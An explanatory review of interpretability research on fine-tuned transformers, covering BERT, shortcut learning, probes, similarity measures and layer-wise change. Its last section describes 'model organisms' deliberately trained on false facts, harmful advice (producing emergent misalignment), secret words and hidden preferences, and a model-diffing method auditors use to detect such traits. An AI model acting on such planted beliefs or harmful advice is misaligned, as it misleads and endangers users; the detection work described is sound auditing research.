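# Where task knowledge resides in fine-tuned transformer models, and how they come to rely on shortcuts

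## BERT, fine-tuning and what it means to locate a skill

Fine-tuning is the usual way to turn a general language model into one that performs a particular task. It takes a pretrained model, which has already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, and trains it a little further on examples of the task, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", or pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first. Afterwards the model can do something it previously did badly or not at all, and some change in its millions or billions of internal numbers must account for the improvement. Researchers have tried to find where in the network that change lies and how much of the network the new ability needs. They have also asked whether the model has learned the task at all, or only some feature that usually accompanies the right answer.

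Most of the founding studies used BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described two sizes of the model in *BERT*. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, the numbers that change during training and stay fixed during use. It is far smaller than the language models of 2026 but has the same main kinds of parts, and it is small enough for a researcher to switch them off one by one.

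### A sentence pair on its way through the network

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, the best-known dataset for the task. Crowdworkers read a sentence from an existing text and wrote three new ones: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that could not be true. In one example, the premise, from the 9/11 Commission's report, is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11", and the hypothesis is "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11". The label is entailment, and all four people who checked it agreed.

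BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It puts a classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator token, SEP, after each sentence. It then turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors representing the token itself, its position and the sentence it belongs to.

Each of the 12 layers has two blocks, following the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The attention block contains 12 attention heads, so BERT-base has 144 in all. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter ones of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the head's output is

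softmax(QKᵀ / √64) V

To update "got", for instance, the head multiplies the query of "got" with the key of every token in both sentences, scales the results, and turns them into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to average the tokens' values. A head that gave "received" a large weight would carry information from the premise's verb to the hypothesis's verb. The other block, the MLP, expands a token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 768. It processes each token separately, so any information about the two sentences in the CLS vector has reached it through attention.

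Both blocks add their output to the vector they receive rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore describe a token's vector at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, with each head contributing its own term. Removing a head means dropping its term from the sum. This description needs a correction for BERT, because Elhage and colleagues were describing GPT-style models and left out normalisation. BERT rescales the vector after every addition, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explains, so dropping one term also changes the scale of the others.

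Each layer of BERT-base has about 2.4 million parameters in its attention block and 4.7 million in its MLP, for a total of about 85 million across the 12 layers. Most of the model's remaining parameters are token embeddings. Studies that examine only attention heads therefore leave out most of the parameters in every layer.

After the last layer, a new classifier takes only the CLS vector as input. For MNLI, the classifier is a 3 × 768 weight matrix that produces one score per label, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These 2,304 weights are the only ones that fine-tuning has to learn from scratch.

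### What the two stages of training optimise

Pretraining uses no task labels. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained BERT to predict the originals from the words on both sides. At the same time, they trained it to predict, from the CLS vector, whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source or was picked at random from elsewhere. The training text was 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and training took a million steps.

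Fine-tuning trains the same network on a new objective, which is to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the task's examples. Every parameter can change, from the embeddings to the last layer (low-rank methods instead freeze the old values and train a small addition). Devlin and colleagues went through each training set three times, 32 examples at a time. That comes to about 37,000 updates for MNLI and fewer than 250 for the smallest task on which they reported a score. The objective depends only on the probabilities given to the correct labels, so it does not favour a change in one part of the network over a change in another, or one feature of the sentences over another that predicts the label equally well. With 110 million parameters and a few thousand to a few hundred thousand examples, many different parameter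 settings will fit the training data.

Most of the tasks come from GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing English datasets. The training-set sizes below are from *GLUE*, and the scores are the test-set results that Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-base.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical English? | 8,500 | 52.1 (correlation × 100) |
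| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 93.5 (accuracy) |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 88.9 (F1) |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 71.2 (F1) |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are these sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 85.8 (correlation × 100) |
| MNLI | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it or neither? | 393,000 | 84.6 (accuracy) |
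| QNLI | Does this sentence from Wikipedia answer the question? | 105,000 | 90.5 (accuracy) |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second, yes or no? | 2,500 | 66.4 (accuracy) |

F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. GLUE's ninth task, WNLI, has 634 training examples and a faulty construction, and Devlin and colleagues left it out of their average. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a network that has lost everything it learned and always answers "same" still reaches about 68% accuracy, which matters when reading later results.

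### Shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. This rule ignores who did what to whom, so it wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". Yet it is right about 89% of the time where it applies in the MNLI training set, with 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. Even the exceptions do little to discourage the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those with a second surface rule about the word "not".

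A feature of this kind is a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so it fails on other data. The core feature, here the relation between the meanings of the two sentences, still predicts the label when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes decision rules by where they fail. A rule that has memorised its training examples fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on those examples and fails only on out-of-distribution data, which is drawn from a different source or built differently. The paper's example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach, because it relied on the grass.

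An ordinary test score therefore cannot distinguish a model that has learned inference from one that has learned to compare words. Testing on text from a new source may not distinguish them either. BERT-base scores 84.6% on MNLI genres it was trained on and 83.4% on genres absent from the training data, but comparing words may work about as well on the new genres, because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in the same way for every genre. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that this way of collecting data caused the shortage of examples in which comparing words fails. To tell the two kinds of model apart, they had to build test pairs in which word overlap is misleading. The same problem arises when researchers try to locate a skill. If they remove parts of BERT and measure the change in its MNLI score, they may find the parts that compare words and report them as the parts that perform inference.

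### Four meanings of "the knowledge is here"

The claim that BERT's skill at MNLI resides in the top layers could mean that those layers *changed* during fine-tuning. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's parameters, attention weights or activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) before and after fine-tuning. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov et al., 2019) compared attention this way and found that it changed most in the last two layers on six of seven GLUE tasks.

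Locating a skill in a layer could also mean finding that the answer can be read from that layer's activations. To test this, researchers freeze the model and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from those activations.

The remaining two meanings are causal, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines both. A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, which is what ablation tests. A part is *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. Studies of sufficiency differ in what they leave in place around the part. Pruning removes the rest of the network. Grafting copies the fine-tuned values of selected parameters into the pretrained model, so a successful graft shows that those values are enough given what pretraining already supplied. Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

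A part of a model can change during fine-tuning without being necessary for the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every parameter of four models, the largest with 7 billion, on sentiment, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns had changed, and used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection in the network would affect the output. The important connections were concentrated in certain layers, which were not necessarily the layers whose attention had changed most. Because the gradient method is approximate, they also corrupted the top-ranked connections directly, and performance fell much further than when they corrupted the same number of random connections. The comparison is by layer, so change and importance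 could still match more closely within a layer. A part can also be necessary without having changed, since a model without its token embeddings fails at every task even if fine-tuning left them unchanged.

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, repeated an early warning that finding a pattern with a probe does not reveal how the model uses it, and that failing to find one does not prove it absent. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates the gap in models that process nested brackets. Probes could recover the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the identity of the last open bracket from the activations. Erasing the directions that encode depth and distance had almost no effect on performance,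 but blocking attention to the last open bracket destroyed it. Brackets are far simpler than English, but because of that simplicity the correct procedure is known, so the result is unlikely to stem from a wrong guess about what the model should compute. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point that a probe establishes only a correlation, and that an intervention is needed to show that altering the activations alters the output.

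Even with interventions, showing that a component is necessary for a skill doesn't show that it is sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers "entailment" when a score exceeds 1, and three heads each add 2 to that score. Any one head is sufficient, but none is necessary, because removing one still leaves a score of 4. If instead there are two heads that each add 1, and the threshold is 1.5, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on one of them, and in general neither quantity bounds the other. Redundancy, as in the first example, matters most for BERT, because an experimenter who removes heads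 one at a time may find that each one is dispensable.

A successful patch can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the patched signal changed the answer through a pathway that had been inactive until the intervention. The patch was enough to produce the behaviour, but the model did not normally produce it that way.

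Some recent work therefore tests for several properties at once. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) trains masks, which are lists of zeros and ones over a model's parameters, to find the parameters that are necessary for, sufficient for and specific to retrieving a fact in a given task. Requiring specificity rules out parameters like the token embeddings, which are necessary for everything the model does.

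Even a well-supported causal location may not be the best place to edit a model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J had learned in pretraining. To locate each fact, they ran the model with a garbled subject and restored clean activations a few layers at a time. They then rewrote the fact by editing the weights of one layer at a time. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 almost always succeeded, even for many facts that tracing had located in other layers.

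## Comparing BERT before and after fine-tuning

Change is the easiest to measure of the four senses in which a skill can have a location, because the researcher has the model from both before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting one set of parameters from the other gives 110 million differences, but these reveal little about what the model now does differently. The early BERT studies therefore ran both versions on the same sentences and compared the activations and attention weights. They agree that fine-tuning usually alters the top layers most and the bottom layers very little, but it is much less clear whether the skill is therefore in the top layers.

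### Probes and similarity tables

A part-of-speech probe learns to predict each word's part of speech from the word's vector at one layer of the frozen model. Its score on new sentences measures how much of that information it can extract. A second probe, trained the same way on the fine-tuned model, shows whether the information is still there.

Probing scores need a baseline because a probe can learn a good deal by itself. Many English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe given only context-free token embeddings already predicts part of speech well. Even the outputs of a BERT with random weights retain information about which words a sentence contains, which a probe can use. Only the margin over these baselines reflects what pretraining has added.

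A probe can detect only the properties a researcher has chosen to test for. Researchers can use representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, without choosing properties in advance. It measures how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another within each model, then correlates the two resulting tables of similarities. It doesn't compare a token's vector in one model directly with its vector in the other, because the two models might encode the same relations along different axes.

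Take four tokens from "The doctor was paid by the actor" and, to keep the arithmetic short, give each an invented vector in two dimensions instead of 768. In the pretrained model "doctor" points at 0°, "actor" at 30°, "paid" at 90° and "by" at 120°. Fine-tuning turns "by" to 60° and leaves the others alone. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the tables are:

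| Pair | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| doctor, actor | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| doctor, paid | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| doctor, by | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| actor, paid | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| actor, by | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| paid, by | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The score is the Pearson correlation between the two columns. The products of their deviations from the column means sum to 0.46, and the squared deviations sum to 1.50 and 0.59, so the correlation is 0.46 / √(1.50 × 0.59), or 0.49. Moving one token changed two of the six similarities and cut the score by about half. If fine-tuning had rotated all four vectors by 45°, every coordinate would be different, but the score would still be 1. This is appropriate for comparing which relations between tokens the model represents. But the later layers depend on particular directions, so a rotation would disrupt them unless they changed too.

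### Three tasks, three depths of change

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) applied both methods to BERT-base. They fine-tuned it on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. In SQuAD, the model marks the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. In dependency parsing, it finds the word that each word depends on grammatically and names the relation. The fine-tuned models performed well, with 83.3% accuracy on MNLI, an F1 of 89.2 on SQuAD, and 96.3% of words correctly attached and labelled in parsing.

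The table gives the F1 scores of probes on pretrained BERT for eight kinds of linguistic information, then the differences from those scores for two baselines and the three fine-tuned models.

| Information | Pretrained | Embeddings only | Random weights | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −24.1 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
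| Grammatical dependency | 95.5 | −15.6 | −18.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Type of entity | 96.2 | −6.6 | −10.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic role | 92.9 | −13.6 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −5.8 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Properties of a role (such as intent) | 84.6 | −6.6 | −12.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relation between entities | 79.5 | −20.7 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

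Fine-tuning on MNLI lowered scores by less than a point on seven of the eight probing tasks. Repeating the fine-tuning with another random seed changed scores by about 0.7 points, so most of these losses are within the noise. The largest loss in any fine-tuned model was 2.9 points, on semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD, which is small compared with the 13.6-point gap between BERT and its own embeddings. Raw scores overstate what the model has learned, since a probe on random weights still scores about 71 on phrase types.

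Merchant and colleagues also used a structural probe. It learns a matrix B such that the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) matches the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's grammatical tree, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' vectors. The probe's performance improved on the parsing model, from as early as layer 5, and fell slightly on the other two models, mainly in the last layer.

Probes still find grammatical information in the vectors after fine-tuning, so a loss of that information is unlikely to explain the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found, in which a model treats "The doctor was paid by the actor" as entailing "The doctor paid the actor." Merchant and colleagues suggest that the model does not always use the information.

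Other work supports the distinction between the information a model contains and the information it uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can contain linguistic properties that the task never required, so a high probe score after fine-tuning is not evidence that the task needs the property.

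Merchant and colleagues measured similarity using 5,000 tokens at a time, or about 12.5 million pairs. They also repeated BERT's pretraining from scratch three times and averaged the results to limit the effect of any single run. On Wikipedia sentences, the MNLI model stayed close to the pretrained one through most layers, with a similarity of 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5, which agrees with the structural probe results.

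A similarity score does not measure whether a change matters for the task, so Merchant and colleagues added two tests of performance. In the first, they froze the embeddings and the bottom layers during fine-tuning. MNLI accuracy did not fall much until the freezing reached the last two layers. SQuAD performance dropped once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance dropped with even fewer layers frozen. In the second, they removed the top layers and fine-tuned the rest. They write that three layers came close to full performance on MNLI and five on SQuAD, although the caption to their graph puts both at about layer 6. Parsing needed more layers than either of those tasks.

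Fine-tuning can teach the full BERT model to do MNLI by changing only its top layers, and if those layers are removed, it can do so by changing the lower ones. MNLI therefore doesn't require the top layers in particular, and the changes concentrate there only when the whole network is available for training. Merchant and colleagues conclude that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing, which is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' finding that comparing words often gives the right label.

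The 0.84 for MNLI was measured on Wikipedia sentences, which resemble the pretraining text. The top layers had changed considerably more on MNLI's own sentence pairs, including pairs the model had not trained on. The paired format did not cause this, since single premises gave a similar trend. Merchant and colleagues read this as a sign that fine-tuning is conservative and leaves the model behaving much as before on text outside the task, though it still slightly changes how the model represents the Wikipedia sentences.

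### Attention maps

Another way to compare the two versions is by where their heads attend. For an input of L tokens, each head produces an L × L table of attention weights, its attention map. Kovaleva and colleagues looked through maps from pretrained and fine-tuned BERTs and kept finding the same five patterns:

- Vertical: all tokens attend to the same one or two tokens, nearly always CLS or SEP.
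- Diagonal: each token attends to the one before or after it.
- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of the two.
- Block: tokens attend within their own sentence of a pair.
- Heterogeneous: the map varies with the input and has no fixed shape.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps by hand, trained an image classifier on them, and used it to sort the maps for seven GLUE tasks. The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% (MRPC) to 61% (QQP). They treat this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could be capturing linguistic structure, because the other patterns mostly follow position or the special tokens.

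They measured change by taking the cosine similarity between each head's attention maps before and after fine-tuning, averaged over up to 1,000 examples. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP. This measure can miss small changes because the largest weights in a map dominate its cosine similarity, and in BERT those weights often go to CLS and SEP. A head could shift a little attention from one content word to another, which might matter for inference, and the score would hardly change.

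Kovaleva and colleagues then compared the scores of three versions of BERT on each task: one pretrained but not fine-tuned, one fine-tuned from random weights, and one pretrained and then fine-tuned, as is usual.

| Task | Pretrained only | Random start, fine-tuned | Pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 31.6 | 68.3 | 82.3 |
| STS-B | 33.1 | 2.9 | 82.7 |
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
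| QQP | 60.9 | 63.2 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 52.7 | 64.6 |
| QNLI | 52.8 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
| MNLI | 31.7 | 61.0 | 78.6 |

The randomly initialised network's scores, in the middle column, are worse than they look. The 68.3% on MRPC is what a model gets by always answering "same". On QQP the F1 score was zero, so the model correctly identified no pairs of matching questions. The scores on RTE and QNLI are about what random guessing would give. SST-2 and MNLI are the only tasks on which the network learned much. Its 61.0% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, shows that the labelled pairs alone can teach a model to predict many of the labels.

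Kovaleva and colleagues concluded from the attention maps and these scores that the last two layers encode the task-specific features responsible for the improvement, while earlier layers supply more basic information. The evidence does not establish this, because the scores are for whole models and do not connect the gain to particular layers. The scores do show that fine-tuning needs pretrained layers, so even if only the top layers changed, most of the ability might still depend on the layers below. A meaningful attention pattern also need not affect performance. Two of pretrained BERT's 144 heads linked words such as verbs to the participants they describe, but disabling either one did not lower the score on any of the tasks.

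### How label clusters move apart

Neither similarity analysis nor attention maps can explain why the changed representations work better. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, looked for an explanation in where the examples of each label lie in the representation space. Their method groups the vectors of labelled examples into non-overlapping clusters, each containing a single label. A linear classifier can separate the labels if there are as many clusters as labels. Having more clusters than labels means that at least one label is spread over several regions.

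They studied five sizes of BERT on tasks such as tagging parts of speech, identifying the meaning of prepositions, and sorting questions into 50 types. When examples with the same label were scattered across many clusters, fine-tuning gathered them into fewer. In the smallest model, part-of-speech tags occupied 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. In BERT-base, the 50 question types went from 162 clusters to 51.

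On the other tasks, BERT-base had already separated the labels before any fine-tuning, so the new classifier could have fitted the training data without a change to the representation. Fine-tuning pushed the clusters apart all the same. Zhou and Srikumar remark that neither the loss nor the optimiser explicitly requires this, but the form of the loss makes it unsurprising. If h is the vector that the classifier reads, W its weight matrix, p the predicted probabilities, and y a vector with a one for the correct label and zeros elsewhere, then the gradient of the loss with respect to h is

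Wᵀ(p − y)

This reaches zero only when the model is completely certain of the correct label. Even when the model already gives that label a probability of 90%, fine-tuning still moves the example's vector further towards it.

Zhou and Srikumar suspected that the wider gaps improve accuracy, and tested this by fine-tuning on one task and probing for another. They probed for the function of prepositions, which has 40 labels. Without fine-tuning, the probe scored 87.75%. Fine-tuning on the same task moved all 40 labels further from their nearest neighbours and raised the score to 89.58%. Fine-tuning on a related task, the prepositions' semantic role, moved 27 labels further away and gave a score of 88.53%. Part-of-speech tagging, which requires the model to treat all prepositions alike, brought all 40 closer together and lowered the score to 83.24%.

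That last figure limits what Merchant and colleagues' probes can establish about forgetting. Pretrained information survived fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD, but a task that rewards merging two categories can make the distinction between them harder to recover. Behaviour is even more fragile than the information probes detect. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on film-review sentiment lowered its score on one translation dataset by 99%. A newly trained probe might still have found plenty of translation knowledge in that model. When Li and colleagues froze the components important to both tasks in a pair and fine-tuned the rest on one task, performance on the other improved in all nine combinations they report, by between 2% and 84%.

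The clusters also changed more in the higher layers. In layer 2, part-of-speech labels shifted by a few units at most, mostly in the same few directions, whereas in layer 12 some moved by more than ten units and in many directions. The distances between labels in the upper layers still had a correlation above 0.5 with the original distances, so fine-tuning had stretched the old arrangement rather than replacing it. Zhou and Srikumar say their analysis does not explain why the higher layers change more.

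### Why the top might change most anyway

Merchant and colleagues suggest one possible reason why the lower layers change less. Training computes the gradient for a given layer by starting from Wᵀ(p − y) at the output and multiplying by the derivative of each layer on the way down. If those factors tend to shrink the gradient, the layers nearest the loss receive the largest gradients, whatever the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because Adam, the usual optimiser for BERT, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size, which largely cancels a uniform shrinkage. The lower layers could still move less if their gradients were noisier and pointed in a different direction at every step.

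Another reason activations differ more in the upper layers is that changes accumulate with depth. Each layer adds to a token's vector, so the vector at layer 12 reflects the changes in all the layers, while the vector at layer 2 reflects the changes in only two. Similarity would therefore tend to fall with depth even if fine-tuning altered every layer equally. The same applies to attention maps, because each head computes its queries and keys from these vectors.

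The last layer must also produce the kind of output the task requires. Merchant and colleagues treat it separately for this reason, since MNLI uses only the CLS vector while SQuAD and parsing use the vectors of all tokens. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares versions of a robotics model that turns images and instructions into movements. Two versions trained on the same tasks, one to output discrete tokens and the other continuous values, had cosine similarities of 0.917 to 0.938 in layer 31, near the top. Versions with the same output format but different sets of training tasks were more similar, at 0.973 to 0.992. Much of what changes near the top may therefore concern the form of the answer.

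None of this explains why fine-tuning on parsing changed BERT from layers 4 and 5 upward, while fine-tuning on MNLI barely changed those layers. Longer training may have contributed, since the parser trained for 20 passes through its data and the standard MNLI recipe uses three. But freezing the lower layers hurt parsing more than the other tasks, which suggests that parsing needed some of the change in those layers.

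Fine-tuning also changes later layers more than earlier ones in decoder models, the GPT-style kind that generate text from left to right. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like representational similarity analysis, compares two tables of pairwise similarities. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the end. They also fine-tuned models themselves and measured the change in attention weights, which does not accumulate from layer to layer as changes in activations do. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the weight change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last, so accumulation cannot fully explain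 the pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest weakening gradients as the cause but did not test that.

They tested which layers are worth training by dividing each model into five blocks and training low-rank additions in only some of them, with a nearly constant number of trainable parameters. For OLMo2-7B, training a single block that was neither first nor last gave 37.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 28% for training all five. In the 1-billion model, training only the top block gave 13.5%, against 19% for all five. With the 13-billion model divided into ten blocks, accuracy on a dataset about toxic language peaked at 47.7% for the fifth block and fell to 38.2% for the tenth. The top layers, which change most when the whole model is trained, were thus among the worst places to put a limited amount of training.

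The apparent contradiction with Merchant and colleagues, who needed only the top layers for MNLI, may come from differences in task and training method. Picking one of three labels demands less than writing out a solution to a mathematics problem, and a low-rank addition has less freedom than full fine-tuning. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 fine-tuned models in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* and found that weight changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with gains in performance. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the block experiments.

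Li and colleagues, who had found that the layers whose attention changes most are not necessarily the ones that matter most, also found that the representations in their four decoder models changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The amount of attention change differed greatly between models. On the measure used, it averaged about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and between 0 and 1 in Llama-2-7B, although the larger model was also trained for fewer epochs on most of the datasets. Evidently, the amount of change is not a reliable measure of how much a model has learned.

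### What a similarity score can miss

A high similarity score may reflect very little of the representation. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) computed the cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens in pretrained BERT, then recomputed it without the one dimension, out of 768, that contributed most. At layer 11, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones, so that single dimension had largely determined which tokens counted as similar. Across the models they tested, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions.

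Merchant and colleagues measured their 0.84 for MNLI at layer 11, the second-to-last layer of BERT-base. They computed it from tables of cosine similarities, so it could depend heavily on whether fine-tuning disturbed that one dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel list the study among those that use cosine similarity, but did not rerun it. They recommend first standardising every dimension to the same mean and spread. The freezing experiment does not depend on cosine similarity, so it is firmer evidence that MNLI requires little change below the top.

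CKA can similarly miss changes that lower a probe's accuracy. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with those of least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERTs pretrained with different random seeds. CKA did not reach that threshold until 97% of the components had been deleted, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It reached the threshold when about 85% of the components had been deleted and the probe's accuracy had dropped to 70%.

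CKA scores can also change while a model's behavior stays almost the same. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers have done this deliberately, altering the representations in several layers to produce scores they chose in advance.

Similarity scores can still be of some use for detecting shortcuts. Ding and colleagues took 100 BERTs fine-tuned on MNLI with different seeds. On McCoy and colleagues' test pairs, where word overlap misleads, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. They compared each model's activations on ordinary MNLI sentences with those of the model that did best on the misleading pairs. Models with less similar activations tended to score further below the best model on those pairs, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 depending on the similarity measure. On two other difficult test sets, with models that also differed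 in their pretraining, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.24. Activations on ordinary text can therefore contain some sign that a model relies on a shortcut, but a general similarity score doesn't detect it reliably.

A finer description of the activations reveals more change. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer decoder, on 2,000 MNLI examples. The cosine similarity between a token's activations before and after fine-tuning was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. In terms of these directions, the similarity was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22.

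Part of that gap may come from the autoencoder. It sets an entry to zero unless its value passes a threshold, so a slight shift in the activations can switch an entry on or off. It was also trained only on the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned one less well. Even so, the entries that change have readable descriptions, so they may show what the model has learned as well as how much it has changed.

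## Reading what was trained from activation differences in newer models

A researcher who has both the base model and the fine-tuned one can measure the direction in which activations moved as well as the distance, and the direction may reveal what the training data contained. This kind of comparison is called model diffing. The researcher runs the same text through both models, subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and interprets the difference. Model diffing would be most useful to an auditor who receives a model without its training data.

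### Five tokens of unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method that needs no text from the fine-tuning domain. They tested it on 33 fine-tuned versions of seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma decoder models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These were "model organisms", which researchers deliberately give an unusual trait. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, for example that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects (emergent misalignment). Another six were trained to play Taboo, a game of giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The last acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

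Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through both versions of each model and recorded the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer. For each position j they averaged the difference over all passages:

δⱼ = mean of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the base model)

If the activation difference for each text has a part that is the same for every text and a part that varies independently between texts, averaging over 10,000 texts leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the varying part to about a hundredth of its size, since √10,000 is 100. The average is then mostly what fine-tuning added regardless of the input.

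The researchers next translated δⱼ into tokens. They gave the model a prompt that repeats each item after an arrow ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. They replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δⱼ and read off the tokens the model predicted. This technique, Patchscope, treats the vector as if it were a word for the model to repeat. For one cake model, the top tokens included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean word for "science". At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the trait. A language model picked the scale that gave the most coherent list, which could make any vector look more meaningful than it is. But the average activations of either model, without the subtraction, gave far fewer relevant tokens.

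They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δⱼ to every token's activation while it answered ordinary requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model wrote "a cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on financial advice began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

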